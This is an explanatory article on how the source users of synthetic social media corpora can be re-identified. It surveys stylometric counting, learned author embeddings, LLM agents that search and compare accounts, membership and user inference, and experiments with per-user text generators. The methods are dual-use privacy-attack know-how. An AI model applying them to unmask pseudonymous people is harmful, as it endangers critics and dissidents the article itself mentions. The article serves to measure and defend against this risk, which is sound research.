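# Re-identifying the Authors of Social Media Posts from Synthetic Text

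## Synthetic corpora, their source users and the attacker

A synthetic corpus is a set of machine-written texts released in place of real texts or alongside them. Tari and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *Measuring Privacy vs. Fidelity in Synthetic Social Media Datasets* that most major platforms forbid researchers to publish the posts they collect. Researchers can share only identifiers, such as tweet numbers, which another team must use to collect the posts again. That team often can't recover the full dataset, because users have deleted some posts, the platform has removed others, and the team may not get access at all. Synthetic posts with the same topics and habits would avoid this problem, and they seem harmless because no person wrote them.

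But synthetic posts imitate posts that people wrote. The source users are everyone whose posts the maker used to train, fine-tune or prompt the generator. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) call it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data is private by nature. Generators memorise, and a synthetic record can be a near-copy of a real one. Their guide covers making synthetic data under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one user, can change what a maker releases.

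The maker of a synthetic corpus can avoid using real posts by asking a general-purpose language model for, say, fifty tweets about late trains. Without real posts, however, it is hard to achieve or even check fidelity, meaning how closely synthetic posts resemble real ones in style, topic, sentiment and form. Most makers who care about fidelity therefore start from real posts.

### Posts that were public already

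Much of that writing was public. If a post is still online under its author's real name, there is little left to protect, because a synthetic version adds little to what a search engine would find. There is more to protect in other posts.

Some source posts no longer exist. If a researcher collected a post before its author deleted it, a synthetic version can bring back its content. Tari and Iamnitchi point out that tracing such a version to the post's author would violate the right to be forgotten, which some legal systems recognise. Deleting a post also removes nothing from the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a model already trained on it, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier models need only one text*.

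Many others appeared under pseudonyms. A pseudonym made the person expensive to find, though not impossible, and for most people that was enough protection. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, call this protection practical obscurity and argue that it no longer exists. Their search agent, built on a large language model (LLM), processed an online profile for one to four dollars. A synthetic post that leads to a pseudonymous account may therefore soon lead to a name.

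Some people are punished for what they post. Tari and Iamnitchi cite an Iranian writer who was sentenced to twelve years after tweeting a dot at the country's supreme leader. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) reports that authorities in at least 57 of the 72 countries it covers arrested or imprisoned people for online expression on social, political or religious topics between June 2024 and May 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Global internet freedom declines for 15th consecutive year* highlights that this number is a record. The 2026 edition of Freedom House's report covers only 38 countries, so it cannot update the count. There are milder cases in democracies. In Arizona, political leaders tried at least twice in twelve months to unmask anonymous online critics, according to Seely (2026), in *These anonymous critics in Arizona were targeted by government*.

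### Three ways to make a synthetic corpus

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing language model on a smaller collection of text, here people's posts. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Each private record is a text with a label, such as a film review marked positive. The maker turns the label into a short prompt and trains the model to continue that prompt with the review. The maker then gives the trained model the same prompts repeatedly and keeps the outputs. This can generate unlimited text, and no synthetic text corresponds to any one real text. The outputs carry over only what training has fixed in the model's weights, which is mostly how the users write in general but can include a phrase memorised word for word from one person.

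Fine-tuning a model to write tweets is also cheap. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four models on 800 or 2,000 tweets, for between three cents and 26 dollars per model. Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote tweets that were too long, full of emojis and short of links and mentions of other users. Fine-tuning removed most of those differences, though the model went from too many hashtags to too few. The tweets used for tuning were different from the tweets the researchers set out to imitate, so a pipeline like theirs has two groups of source users, and it is easy to overlook one of them.

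The maker of a synthetic corpus decides whether to keep account labels, which are tags that show which posts share an author, such as a real handle or an invented number. The labels are lost if the training prompts contain only a topic or a sentiment, but if the prompts contain "post by user 17", the model will write as user 17 on request.

Prompting with examples requires no training. The maker pastes a few real posts into the prompt and asks for more like them. Tari and Iamnitchi, who worked with Instagram posts by Dutch influencers, asked for five new posts true to the content and writing style of the examples. Dawkins and colleagues asked for ten variations on a single tweet. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so an attacker who later queries the same public model will not find the examples there unless the provider trains on its customers' prompts. But the prompt contains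 the exact text of the posts, and the model can copy a rare fact or a favorite phrase into its output. *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025) reports that including a few real examples in the prompt made synthetic medical reports more similar to genuine ones.

Dawkins and colleagues also had GPT-4o reduce each tweet to a description of its topic and stance, and then gave a model only the description, which keeps the author's opinion but not the wording.

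If all the examples in a prompt come from one account, the output can be labelled with that account. If the maker mixes examples from ten accounts in one prompt, each synthetic post has ten partial sources and no single correct author.

Rewriting turns each post into one synthetic post. The maker may ask for a plain paraphrase or a change of voice. Tari and Iamnitchi, for example, told their models to rewrite posts as Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf or another twentieth-century writer. Rewriting is meant to preserve the meaning of a post, but it often preserves other features too. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reports that simple paraphrasing tends to keep sentence structure and high-level phrasing, which can reveal the author.

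Rewriting keeps account labels most easily of the three routes, since each synthetic post comes from one source post and so has one author. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) studies a release of this kind, with many synthetic texts under each pseudonymous account. Anyone following how individuals change over time needs the labels, and so does an attacker trying to collect everything that comes from one person.

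### What the attacker starts with

Attackers differ first in their candidate list. With a closed list, the attacker knows that the true author is one of the names and only has to choose. With an open list, the author may be missing, and a careful attacker must sometimes decline to answer. Lermen and colleagues show how much this changes. Let $\pi$ be the share of queries whose author is on the list. Among those, let TPR be the share for which the attack names the right person and FMR the share for which it names a wrong one. Let FPIR be the share of the remaining queries, those with no author on the list, for which it names anyone at all. Then precision, the share of the attacker's accusations that are correct, is

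$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+\pi\,\text{FMR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPIR}}.$$

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 40% and both error rates are 5%. If every author is on the list, 40 of every 45 accusations are correct, a precision of 89%. If only one author in a hundred is listed, the same attack has a precision of 7%. Of 10,000 posts, 100 have a listed author, and the attack gets 40 of these right and 5 wrong. The other 9,900 posts produce 495 accusations, all false.

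An attacker may also have no list. Desai and colleagues gave frontier models a text and asked who wrote it, so the candidates were, in effect, everyone whose writing the models had absorbed in training. A list still helps. Accuracy on anonymous peer reviews rose from 55% to 76% when the models were given the names on the conference's public reviewer list. That list was incomplete because some reviewers had opted out, so no attack could have scored above 84%.

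The attacks also differ in what labelled writing the attacker already holds, meaning genuine text with a known author. Tari and Iamnitchi assume an attacker who has never seen the source posts but has trained on many other posts by the same 132 influencers. Ma and colleagues' main attacker needs no genuine writing and compares bundles of synthetic texts with each other, where each bundle is several texts known to come from the same account and analysed together. They also test an attacker who holds news articles by known journalists and tries to match them to synthetic tweets.

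The last difference is what the attacker can access. With model access, the attacker can query the generator. In the version that Meeus and colleagues test, the attacker chooses any text and reads the probabilities that the fine-tuned model gives to each successive word or word fragment. If these are suspiciously high, the model has probably trained on that text. With text-only access, the attacker has only the released synthetic corpus and must look in it for traces of the source posts. Publishers of synthetic posts usually have the text-only attacker in mind, but they also face the attacker with model access if they put the fine-tuned model online.

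### Four questions an attacker may ask

In authorship attribution, the attacker picks the most likely author of a text from a list of candidates. Authorship verification is the narrower task of deciding whether two texts, or two sets of texts, have the same author. It needs no list of candidates and can show that two pseudonymous accounts belong to one person without naming that person.

Membership inference means determining whether a known text was in the training data. The attacker already has the text, so the attack reveals no new writing, but it can still do harm. Ma and colleagues built one of their corpora from Reddit posts about financial hardship and poverty, and showing that someone's post is in such a collection also shows that the person belongs to the group it describes. To measure this leakage, auditors create artificial records called canaries, decide by coin toss whether each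 goes into the training data, and check whether an attack can identify the ones that were included.

User inference tests whether any of a person's texts were in the training data, using other texts by the same person. The threat is realistic because few attackers hold the exact post, but anyone can collect what a person has written elsewhere. It is also harder to defend against than inference about a single post, because a generator that hides whether each post was used may still reveal the presence of someone who contributed four hundred.

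Attribute inference means deducing a personal characteristic, such as age or place of residence, from text, without needing a name or a list of candidates. For example, if a rewritten post still mentions a night shift and a particular tram line, an attacker can considerably narrow down the writer's likely job and place of residence.

### Measuring success

Suppose a lab releases synthetic posts based on the writing of ten members of a cycling forum. An attacker has older posts by all ten and, for each of five synthetic posts, ranks the members from most to least likely source. The true source ranks first, third, second, seventh and first for the five posts.

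Top-one accuracy is the share of cases in which the attacker ranks the true author first, here two out of five, or 40%. Recall at k (R@k) is the share of cases in which the true author is among the attacker's k best guesses. Here R@3 is 80% and R@8 is 100%. The R@8 figure means very little, since eight random guesses out of ten candidates would include the true author 80% of the time. Ma and colleagues also report R@8, but with 250 accounts, where random guessing would reach 3.2%. Some studies add the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the true author's position, which is 0.60 in the cycling example.

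Membership and user inference need other measures because the answer is yes or no, while the attack produces a score. For example, the same attacker might hold nine genuine forum posts, four of which the lab used. The attack gives those four members scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five non-members 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. The member scores higher in fifteen of the twenty possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

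The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is the share of members the attack identifies when it may wrongly accuse almost no non-members. If the attacker tolerates no false accusations, the threshold must be above 0.8, the highest non-member score, and only one member in four scores above it. If that non-member's score rises to 0.95, the AUC falls only from 0.75 to 0.70, but the true positive rate falls from 25% to zero. An attack can also perform poorly on average and still identify a few people with certainty. In practice, researchers set the tolerance at 1% or less, which takes hundreds of non-members to measure.

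### What 20% means, and 20% of what

A re-identification rate is the share of posts or accounts that an attack links to the right person. It is hard to interpret without the chance rate, which is how often an attacker would succeed by guessing. With 10 candidates, a uniform guess is right 10% of the time, so 20% accuracy is twice chance. With 600 candidates, a uniform guess is right 0.17% of the time, so 20% accuracy is 120 times chance.

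Uniform guessing can be too weak a baseline when some users post much more than others. If one of the ten cyclists wrote a fifth of the posts, an attacker who always names that cyclist is right 20% of the time. In the Instagram collection that Tari and Iamnitchi used, the busiest of the 132 authors wrote 6,018 of some 116,000 posts. Always naming that author would be right about 5% of the time on the full collection, against 0.8% for a uniform guess. Because a few prolific authors can dominate accuracy, Tari and Iamnitchi also report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each author and takes the unweighted average, so an author with 15 posts counts as much as one with thousands.

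An attacker who names someone for every post is wrong four times out of five, whether there are 10 candidates or 600, so the longer list does not put the person behind any single post at greater risk. The number of candidates matters when the attacker can combine guesses across posts. Suppose the corpus has account labels, and the attack is right on 20% of one account's 100 posts. If each guess counts as a vote, the true author gets about 20. With 600 candidates, the 80 wrong votes are spread over 599 people, far fewer than one each if the errors are random, so the account is practically identified. With 10 candidates, each wrong name gets about nine votes, so the true author probably still wins, but by a smaller margin. Real errors are not random, though. An attack that confuses one cyclist with another who writes similarly will repeat that mistake across the account's posts, and the wrong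 person will get the most votes.

The share of posts an attack identifies does not determine the share of accounts it identifies. An attack that identifies 20% of posts might identify every post by a fifth of the users and none by anybody else. It might instead identify one post in five by every user, in which case an attacker who has account labels and attacks enough posts could identify all the users. Desai and colleagues report both rates for genuine Reddit comments. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 31% of the comments, and it named 26% of the 860 users at least once. These two rates are close, but they need not be. If the publisher has removed the account labels, the attacker must first use verification to group the posts by account before counting votes.

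## How genuine short posts identify their authors

An attack on a synthetic corpus works only if clues to the author of a genuine post survive in the synthetic text. The invented post "ugh the 14 is late AGAIN.. third time this wk @citytram 😭 #commuterlife" contains clues in both its style and its content. The stylistic clues include the lower-case opening, two dots where most people type three, capitals for emphasis, and "wk" for "week". The content clues include tram line 14, the company's handle, and a daily commute. Hashtags and emojis can be either kind of clue. For example, the tag #commuterlife names a topic, but a habit of ending every post with exactly one hashtag is part of the writer's style.

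Function words also reveal who wrote a longer text. These are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but", which people use whatever the subject and mostly without thinking. Short posts contain few of them (the invented post has only "the", "is" and "this"), so methods that work on essays can fail on tweets. Habitual word pairs, such as "late again", are rarer still in a single post.

Whether synthetic text keeps a person's style or the content of their posts depends on how it is generated. A paraphrasing model will probably remove the two dots and keep the tram line. A model fine-tuned on the same person's posts and then prompted to write about cooking may keep the dots and never mention a tram.

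### Counting letters and words

The oldest method is to count stylistic habits and compare the counts. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) applied it to 100,000 candidate authors, when almost all earlier work had stopped at a few hundred. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post by one of the researchers, gives the example of "since" and "because". People differ in how often they choose one word over the other, so each use gives some evidence about the writer, typically less than one bit.

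Suppose Anna writes "because" 80% of the time and "since" 20%, while Ben uses them equally. A text with eight uses of "because" and two of "since" is more likely to come from Anna by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{8}\times\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right)^{2}\approx 6.9,$$

which is about 2.8 bits of evidence. Picking one author out of 100,000 takes almost 17 bits. The attacker therefore needs many different markers or a lot of text, and a tweet has room for "because" perhaps once.

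Narayanan's team reduced each blog post to about 1,200 numbers, including the frequencies of function words and of words in capitals, and chose to leave out topic words. They removed three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and tried to find the blog they came from. The average blog had 20 labelled posts. The first guess was right about 20% of the time, against a chance rate of 0.001%, and the right blog was among the top 20 guesses in about 35% of cases. When the classifier could decline to answer, more than 80% of its guesses were correct and it still identified about one author in ten. The team also tested about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same person, and in 12% of cases they could find the second blog from the first.

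Blog posts are much longer than tweets. Almishari, Kaafar and colleagues (2014), in *Are 140 Characters Enough?*, got around the shortness of tweets by counting letters and pairs of letters instead of words. Even a short tweet contains dozens of letter pairs. For each user $U$, their classifier estimates from labelled tweets how often each of the 676 possible pairs occurs. It then scores a batch of anonymous tweets containing the pairs $t_1, t_2, \dots$ as

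$$\text{score}(U)=\sum_i \log P(t_i\mid U)$$

and names the user with the highest score. This is the "because" calculation repeated for every pair of letters. The method is called naive Bayes because it naively treats the pairs as independent of each other.

The tweets were from 2009 and came from two groups, one of 8,262 accounts with at least 2,000 tweets each and one of 10,000 accounts with 300 to 400 each. Given 100 anonymous tweets from one account, the classifier named the right account 95% of the time in the more prolific group and 87% in the other. Random guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time. The frequencies of the 26 letters alone were enough to name the right account 74% of the time in the more prolific group. Among 3,179 accounts, the letters inside hashtags were enough to rank the right account in the top ten 67% of the time.

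These rates probably overstate the method's accuracy. Almishari's team shuffled each account's tweets before setting aside the anonymous ones, so an anonymous tweet could come from the same afternoon and the same conversation as a labelled one. The team also counted letters across the full text of each tweet, so the letters in a friend's handle or a favourite team's name mattered as much as any habit of style. In a second test, closer to a real attack, the researchers found 14 people who had publicly said they ran more than one account, often a personal one and one on a particular topic, and mixed those accounts into the two large groups. With more than 20 tweets from one account, the classifier ranked the same person's other account first for all 14. This result is impressive, but the sample is tiny, and people who announce their second account have no reason to disguise it.

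Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) achieved high accuracy within blogs, within Twitter feeds and within Reddit comments, but accuracy fell steeply when the labelled and anonymous texts came from different platforms. The brevity of tweets may not explain this drop. *Trilateral Large-Scale OSN Account Linkability Study* (2015), which matched accounts across Twitter, Yelp and Flickr using simple stylistic counts, found that tweets profiled a writer better than Yelp reviews, although reviews had no length limit. This is possibly because Yelp users write mostly about restaurants and hotels, while Twitter users write about anything.

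### Learned author embeddings

Counting requires someone to decide what to count. Since about 2019, researchers have instead trained neural networks to turn a batch of posts into an embedding, a list of numbers like coordinates on a map. Training moves the embeddings of batches by the same author closer together and those of batches by different authors further apart. Account names already show which posts belong together, so nobody has to label them by hand. A trained network can also embed posts from accounts that were not in its training data, so an attacker does not need to retrain it for each new list of candidates.

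*A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking* (Khan, Fleming and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to link posts by the same person, using 300 million Reddit posts by a million users. The network takes up to 16 posts at once but reads only the first 32 tokens (words or word fragments) of each. During training, the batches of posts from one account came from different periods, so that the network could not rely on what the person was discussing that week. In the test, the network was given 16 posts by one person and ranked 111,396 possible authors. Using text alone, it placed the right author in the top eight 51% of the time, compared with 0.007% by chance and 29% for an earlier embedding method.

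*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, the best-known network of this kind, which researchers still use in 2026. Its training starts from a language model's representation of the text and adjusts that representation to separate authors. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) describes LUAR as robust across topics and domains.

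*Layered Insights* (2025) reports less reassuring results. On one Reddit test, LUAR had the right author in its top eight 61% of the time after training on Reddit and Amazon reviews, but only 20% after training on Amazon reviews and fan fiction. Using all layers of the underlying model raised the 20% to 30%. Networks trained on Reddit work better on other kinds of text. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested whether a Reddit-trained LUAR could tell if two blog posts were by the same author. Its AUC was 0.76 with single posts, while comparing weighted word counts scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. With five posts per author, LUAR's AUC rose to 0.96.

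### Language models that compare and search

An attacker who uses a large language model does not need to train anything. The simplest use is verification. Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, showed models 20 older posts by a user of X, formerly Twitter, then asked them to sort 20 newer posts by that user from 20 posts that other people wrote in the same period. GPT-4 averaged an F1 score of 0.845, where random guessing would give about 0.5. It scored 0.85 on posts from 2024 onwards, which were too recent for its training data, so it had not simply memorised who wrote what. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. Changing how the researchers picked the other people's posts, for example at random, by similar topic or from the user's followers, moved accuracy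 by 17 percentage points on average, while changing how they picked the users moved it by six.

Language models can also rank many texts at once. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) gave models one text and a set of others without author names, and asked which ones the same person had written. If the set was too large for a model to read, an embedding search first selected the texts most similar to the query. Lermen and colleagues built a larger attack on the same principle. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, an embedding search finds a shortlist of similar accounts, and a stronger model reads them and either picks a match or declines. The attack then ranks the matches by confidence so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

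They tested it on 987 people whose Hacker News profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They deleted the links, names and other direct identifiers, and searched for each person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the cutoff set so that 90% of its accusations were correct, the attack identified 55% of the people. In another test they split each Reddit user's comment history in two, removed a year of comments between the halves, and searched for the later half among 10,000 candidates. Each half had at least 100 comments. The attack identified a third of the users when 99% of its accusations were correct. An older method, which compared the Reddit communities people had posted in, identified almost nobody even when the cutoff was lowered to 90% correct.

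Lermen's team acknowledge that both tests are biased. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and the two halves of one account's Reddit history are more alike than a main account and a secret one would be. The attack could therefore identify a smaller share of people in practice.

### Longer lists, shorter texts, more posts

More candidates make every attack less accurate, but weak attacks lose the most. When Almishari and colleagues increased the number of accounts from 1,000 to the full 8,262 or 10,000, the letter-pair classifier lost at most seven points of top-one accuracy. The single-letter classifier lost up to 20 points for the less prolific users, even though it was allowed ten guesses. Lermen and colleagues saw the same pattern on Hacker News. As the number of candidates rose from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people found at 90% precision fell from 68% to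 55% for the full attack and from 48% to 27% for the embedding search alone. Their fitted line implies that the full attack loses about nine points for every tenfold increase in candidates. Extrapolated to a million candidates, it would still find 45% of people.

Shorter texts reduce accuracy more. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models on text in ten languages. For each query text, the model searched 21,808 others for one by the same author. Random guessing would score about 0.02% on Success@5, the benchmark's counterpart of R@5. The verification task uses the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cutoff where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

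| Length of text | Best Success@5 | Best equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 tokens | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| 11–100 tokens | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| 101–500 tokens | 43.9% | 6.0% |
| over 500 tokens | 54.3% | 4.8% |

Most tweets belong in the second row. The mix of languages and genres changes from row to row, as well as the length. On social media posts of all lengths, the best model reached 23.6% and a simple comparison of character sequences reached 19.8%, so large neural networks added little. But these models were not trained to tell authors apart, and one text per query is the hardest setting for an attacker.

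The verification figures in the table look much better than the search figures, and the two are easy to confuse. Finding one account among thousands takes much stronger evidence than comparing two accounts. Across all lengths, the best verifier had an equal error rate of 7.6%. At that rate, a search that included 21,807 wrong candidates would produce about 1,650 false matches alongside the one true match. Many of the wrong pairs were probably in different languages, which makes them easy to reject.

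Pooling several posts by the same author gives more evidence of who wrote them. In the experiment with 100,000 blogs, the first guess was right 7.5% of the time with one anonymous post, 20% with three and 25% with ten. Most of the gain came by the third post, but those posts were long. Tweets require more pooling. Among the 8,262 prolific accounts, the letter-pair classifier ranked the right account in its top ten for 67% of five-tweet batches, 84% of ten-tweet batches and 95% of twenty-tweet batches. More labelled writing also helps, and bloggers with 40 to 50 labelled posts could be identified from three anonymous posts 30–35% of the time.

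### Separating style from content

Most of these attacks use both writing style and topic, so a high score doesn't show which one they relied on. Wen and colleagues separated the two using *Guardian* articles. Their matching pairs were by the same author on different topics, and their non-matching pairs were by different authors on the same topic, so an attacker who relied on topic would get the answers backwards. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, GPT-4-turbo's claimed matches were correct 74% of the time, and it found half of the true ones. GPT-3.5-turbo and the Chinese model Kimi were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4-turbo's precision was very good on the other datasets, where the pairs weren't built this way. This suggests that the models of 2024 relied on topic whenever they could.

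Metadata also helps identify authors. When Khan and colleagues gave their network the hour of each post, the share of authors ranked in the top eight rose from 51% to 59%, and adding the Reddit community raised it to 76%. The community mostly indicates topic. The hour is separate from both style and content, and a publisher can remove it by releasing synthetic posts without timestamps.

Style alone can identify an author, as the blog experiment with topic-free features showed, and so can content. Lermen and colleagues represented 9,781 Reddit users only by their opinions about films and tried to match each person's comments in the main film community with their comments in smaller ones. None of these opinions was secret, but few people share ten of them. At 90% precision, the attack identified 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned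 ten or more.

The two kinds of attack would perform very differently on rewritten posts. The blog researchers reported that authors could mislead their classifier by changing their style by hand, which a paraphrasing model does automatically. The attack by Lermen's team discards most of the original wording in its first step, when it turns an account's posts into a list of facts about the owner, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby. A paraphrase that keeps those facts would probably produce much the same list.

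## Models trained to write as each user

Rewriting weakens an author's habits, but research on how people differ in their language needs synthetic accounts that differ from each other as the real ones did. In a paper first posted in 2016, three researchers proposed a way to make such accounts. They trained one neural network on tweets by 627 people, labeling every character with its author, and then used it to write new tweets as each person.

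They offered this as a defence against attribution by writing style, and they tested it by attacking their own synthetic corpus.

### How one network learns 627 people

The network reads a tweet one character at a time and predicts the next character. It is recurrent, meaning that it keeps a memory, a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}_t$, and updates it after each character. When user $u$ types character $\mathbf{c}_t$, the update is

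$$\mathbf{h}_t=\phi\left(W_{in}\,\mathbf{c}_t+W_{user}\,\mathbf{e}_u+W_{rec}\,\mathbf{h}_{t-1}\right).$$

Each $W$ is a table of learned weights, and $\phi$ is a fixed function that keeps the numbers in range. The user index $\mathbf{e}_u$ is a list of 627 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in position $u$. Multiplying it by $W_{user}$ picks out that user's column of weights, which the network adds at every step. All users share the other weights, which capture how tweets are usually written, so the column captures how that user's tweets differ from the usual pattern.

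From its memory the network computes a score $s_k$ for every possible next character $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid u,\text{text so far})=\frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j/\tau)}.$$

To write as user 17, the researchers set the index to 17 and started from an empty input. They drew a character from these probabilities, fed it back in, and drew the next.

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. If the network gives an option probability $p$ at temperature 1, then at any other temperature its probability is proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. Temperatures below 1 therefore exaggerate a person's habits, and temperatures above 1 weaken them. Anna, for example, prefers "because" to "since" by four to one. If the network chooses between the two words in one step, it matches her habit at temperature 1 and writes "because" 80% of the time. At 0.5 the odds rise to 16 to 1, or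 94%, and at 1.75 they fall to 2.2 to 1, or 69%. Ben, who has no preference, stays at 50% at every temperature.

The researchers built three versions of the network: a simple recurrent one, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), and a Delta-RNN, which uses a learned gate to control how much new information enters its memory. They generated a corpus from each version at five temperatures.

### The attack on the Twitter corpus

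The tweets came from a random sample of German Twitter users, and the researchers kept only the English tweets. They split these into 386,684 attack tweets, about 617 per user, and 62,073 release tweets, about 99 per user. The attacker knows who wrote each attack tweet and must work out which of the 627 users is behind each account in the release. The success rates are the share of users identified, so random guessing would get one user right on average, or 0.16%. Always naming the most prolific user would do no better.

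Each of the twenty attacks combined one of five ways of describing the text (single words, word pairs, single characters, character pairs or a set of stylistic measures) with one of four standard classifiers. The best attack on real tweets used word pairs and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates one author's texts from the others'.

The researchers compared their networks with two older defences, redaction and translation. For redaction, they deleted every hashtag and handle. For translation, they used Google Translate to turn the redacted tweets into Arabic and back into English. The table gives the best attack's results and how closely the word-pair frequencies in each user's synthetic or altered tweets matched those in their real tweets, where 1 is a perfect match.

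| Released corpus | Top-one rate | Users identified, of 627 | Word-pair similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tweets | 82% | 514 | 1.00 |
| Redacted | 52% | 326 | 0.78 |
| Redacted and translated | 35% | 219 | 0.51 |
| Delta-RNN, temperature 0.5 | 56% | 351 | 0.56 |
| Delta-RNN, temperature 1 | 44% | 276 | 0.55 |
| Delta-RNN, temperature 1.5 | 18% | 113 | 0.39 |
| Delta-RNN, temperature 1.75 | 8% | 50 | 0.31 |

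The researchers concluded that neural models significantly lower the risk compared with earlier methods, with little loss of usefulness, but their figures support this only at some settings. At temperature 1, the Delta-RNN exposed 57 more users than translation did, and the GRU exposed 332, six more than deleting the hashtags and handles. The simple recurrent network exposed 194 users at temperature 1, fewer than translation, but it was slightly worse than translation at 0.25 and 0.5. The Delta-RNN became safer than translation only at 1.5, and the GRU only at 1.75.

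The text generated at the safe settings is barely intelligible. One sample at temperature 1.75 includes "One has micror liden by did masqs i awake imemiquz." Even at temperature 1, the Delta-RNN wrote "I learned it will tell be same". None of the four usefulness measures tested whether a tweet made sense. Sentiment agreement with the real corpus was still 0.85 at temperature 1.75, which suggests that this measure can't distinguish a usable corpus from a useless one.

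The comparison was also unfair to the networks. The translated corpus had been redacted, which alone stopped the attacker from re-identifying 188 people, but the synthetic corpora still contained hashtags and handles because the networks had learned to write them. A synthetic corpus without them might have been safer than translation at temperature 1, but the researchers did not make one. The hashtags and handles probably also explain the networks' biggest advantage in usefulness. A classifier looking for mentions of the band One Direction scored 0.84 on real tweets and 0.51 on the Delta-RNN's tweets at temperature 1, but only 0.09 after translation and 0.02 after redaction.

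Two of the four measures of usefulness compared each user's word and word-pair frequencies with those in the original tweets, and the best attack also relied on word-pair frequencies. A synthetic corpus with perfect word-pair similarity would give that attack the same evidence as the real tweets. Preserving individual vocabulary in synthetic accounts therefore also preserves information that identifies the individual.

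### Temperature as a privacy control

A publisher can raise the temperature without retraining the model until the risk looks acceptable, but this only weakens a user's habits and doesn't remove them. When Anna's rate of "because" falls from 80% to 69%, each use gives about 0.10 bits of evidence that the writer is Anna and not Ben, down from 0.28. An attacker then needs about 2.7 times as much text to reach the same confidence. Releasing three times as many posts per account would cancel this protection.

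In the Twitter experiment the rate fell faster than this, probably because the network wrote one character at a time. If each character has a 1% chance of being wrong, 63% of hundred-character tweets contain at least one error. One misspelled word spoils two word pairs, and the network then has to continue from a string it never saw in training. Much of the protection at 1.75 therefore came from broken spelling, which also spoiled the tweets for readers.

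Lowering the temperature did not steadily raise the risk either. The Delta-RNN's rate rose from 44% at temperature 1 to 56% at 0.5, then fell to 54% at 0.25. According to the researchers, at very low temperatures the network drops the rare words from each person's vocabulary, and rare words identify people well. A publisher can't assume the safest temperature is at one end of the scale.

No temperature guarantees a limit on what an attacker can learn. The 8% at temperature 1.75 is 50 times chance, and it was the best result from twenty attacks, all trained on clean, real tweets. An attacker who trained on deliberately garbled tweets, or used one of the later author embeddings, might do better.

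Modern language models have made the garbling unnecessary. They write in whole words and word fragments, so their errors rarely look like "imemiquz". Dawkins and colleagues showed 250 people tweets from humans and from a fine-tuned GPT-4o, and the participants told them apart 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The model was trained on tweets in general, not on those of particular users, but the result shows how fluent a synthetic corpus can now be at ordinary settings. Publishers therefore have little reason to accept nonsense, and they lose whatever protection it gave.

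A more selective control is to change only the texts that stand out. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) describes a system that measures the average cosine distance between each text's style embedding and those of a set of earlier texts. If the average is large, the system prompts the language model for a neutral and formal rewrite. This limits the loss of fidelity to the people who most need protection. But because the system checks each text separately, someone whose posts are each only slightly unusual may pass every check and still be recognisable from a hundred of them.

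### One model per person

The opposite design trains a separate model for each person. In *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?*, Jones, Nurse and Li (2022) tested whether an impersonator could fool attribution software. For each of 100 bloggers and 100 Twitter users, they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 50 to 250 of that person's posts. Each copy then generated 100 new posts. Removing exact duplicates and posts under five words left about 85 to 90 tweets per Twitter user, averaging 14 words. Classifiers trained on the real posts then assigned each synthetic post to one of five candidates, so the chance rate was 20%.

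An impersonator succeeds when the classifier attributes the text to the person being imitated. If that person is a source user of a synthetic corpus, the same attribution re-identifies them.

The classifiers usually attributed synthetic posts to the user being imitated. On the blogs, the two strongest did so with F1 scores above 0.8, close to their scores on real posts. But their training data included the posts used to tune GPT-2, so they could have relied on copied phrases. Jones and his co-authors therefore repeated the test with classifiers trained only on posts that had not been used to tune GPT-2, which is also the more likely situation for someone trying to identify users from released synthetic posts. The best F1 score was 0.77 on blogs and 0.71 on tweets. The best tweet classifier had scored 0.80 on real tweets, with slightly more training data, so the synthetic tweets kept most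 of what made the real ones attributable.

Fifty posts were enough to tune a model to imitate a user convincingly, and adding more made little difference. When the team trained classifiers only on stylistic measures, such as the rate of capital letters and average word length, performance hardly changed, so the imitations didn't depend on topic alone.

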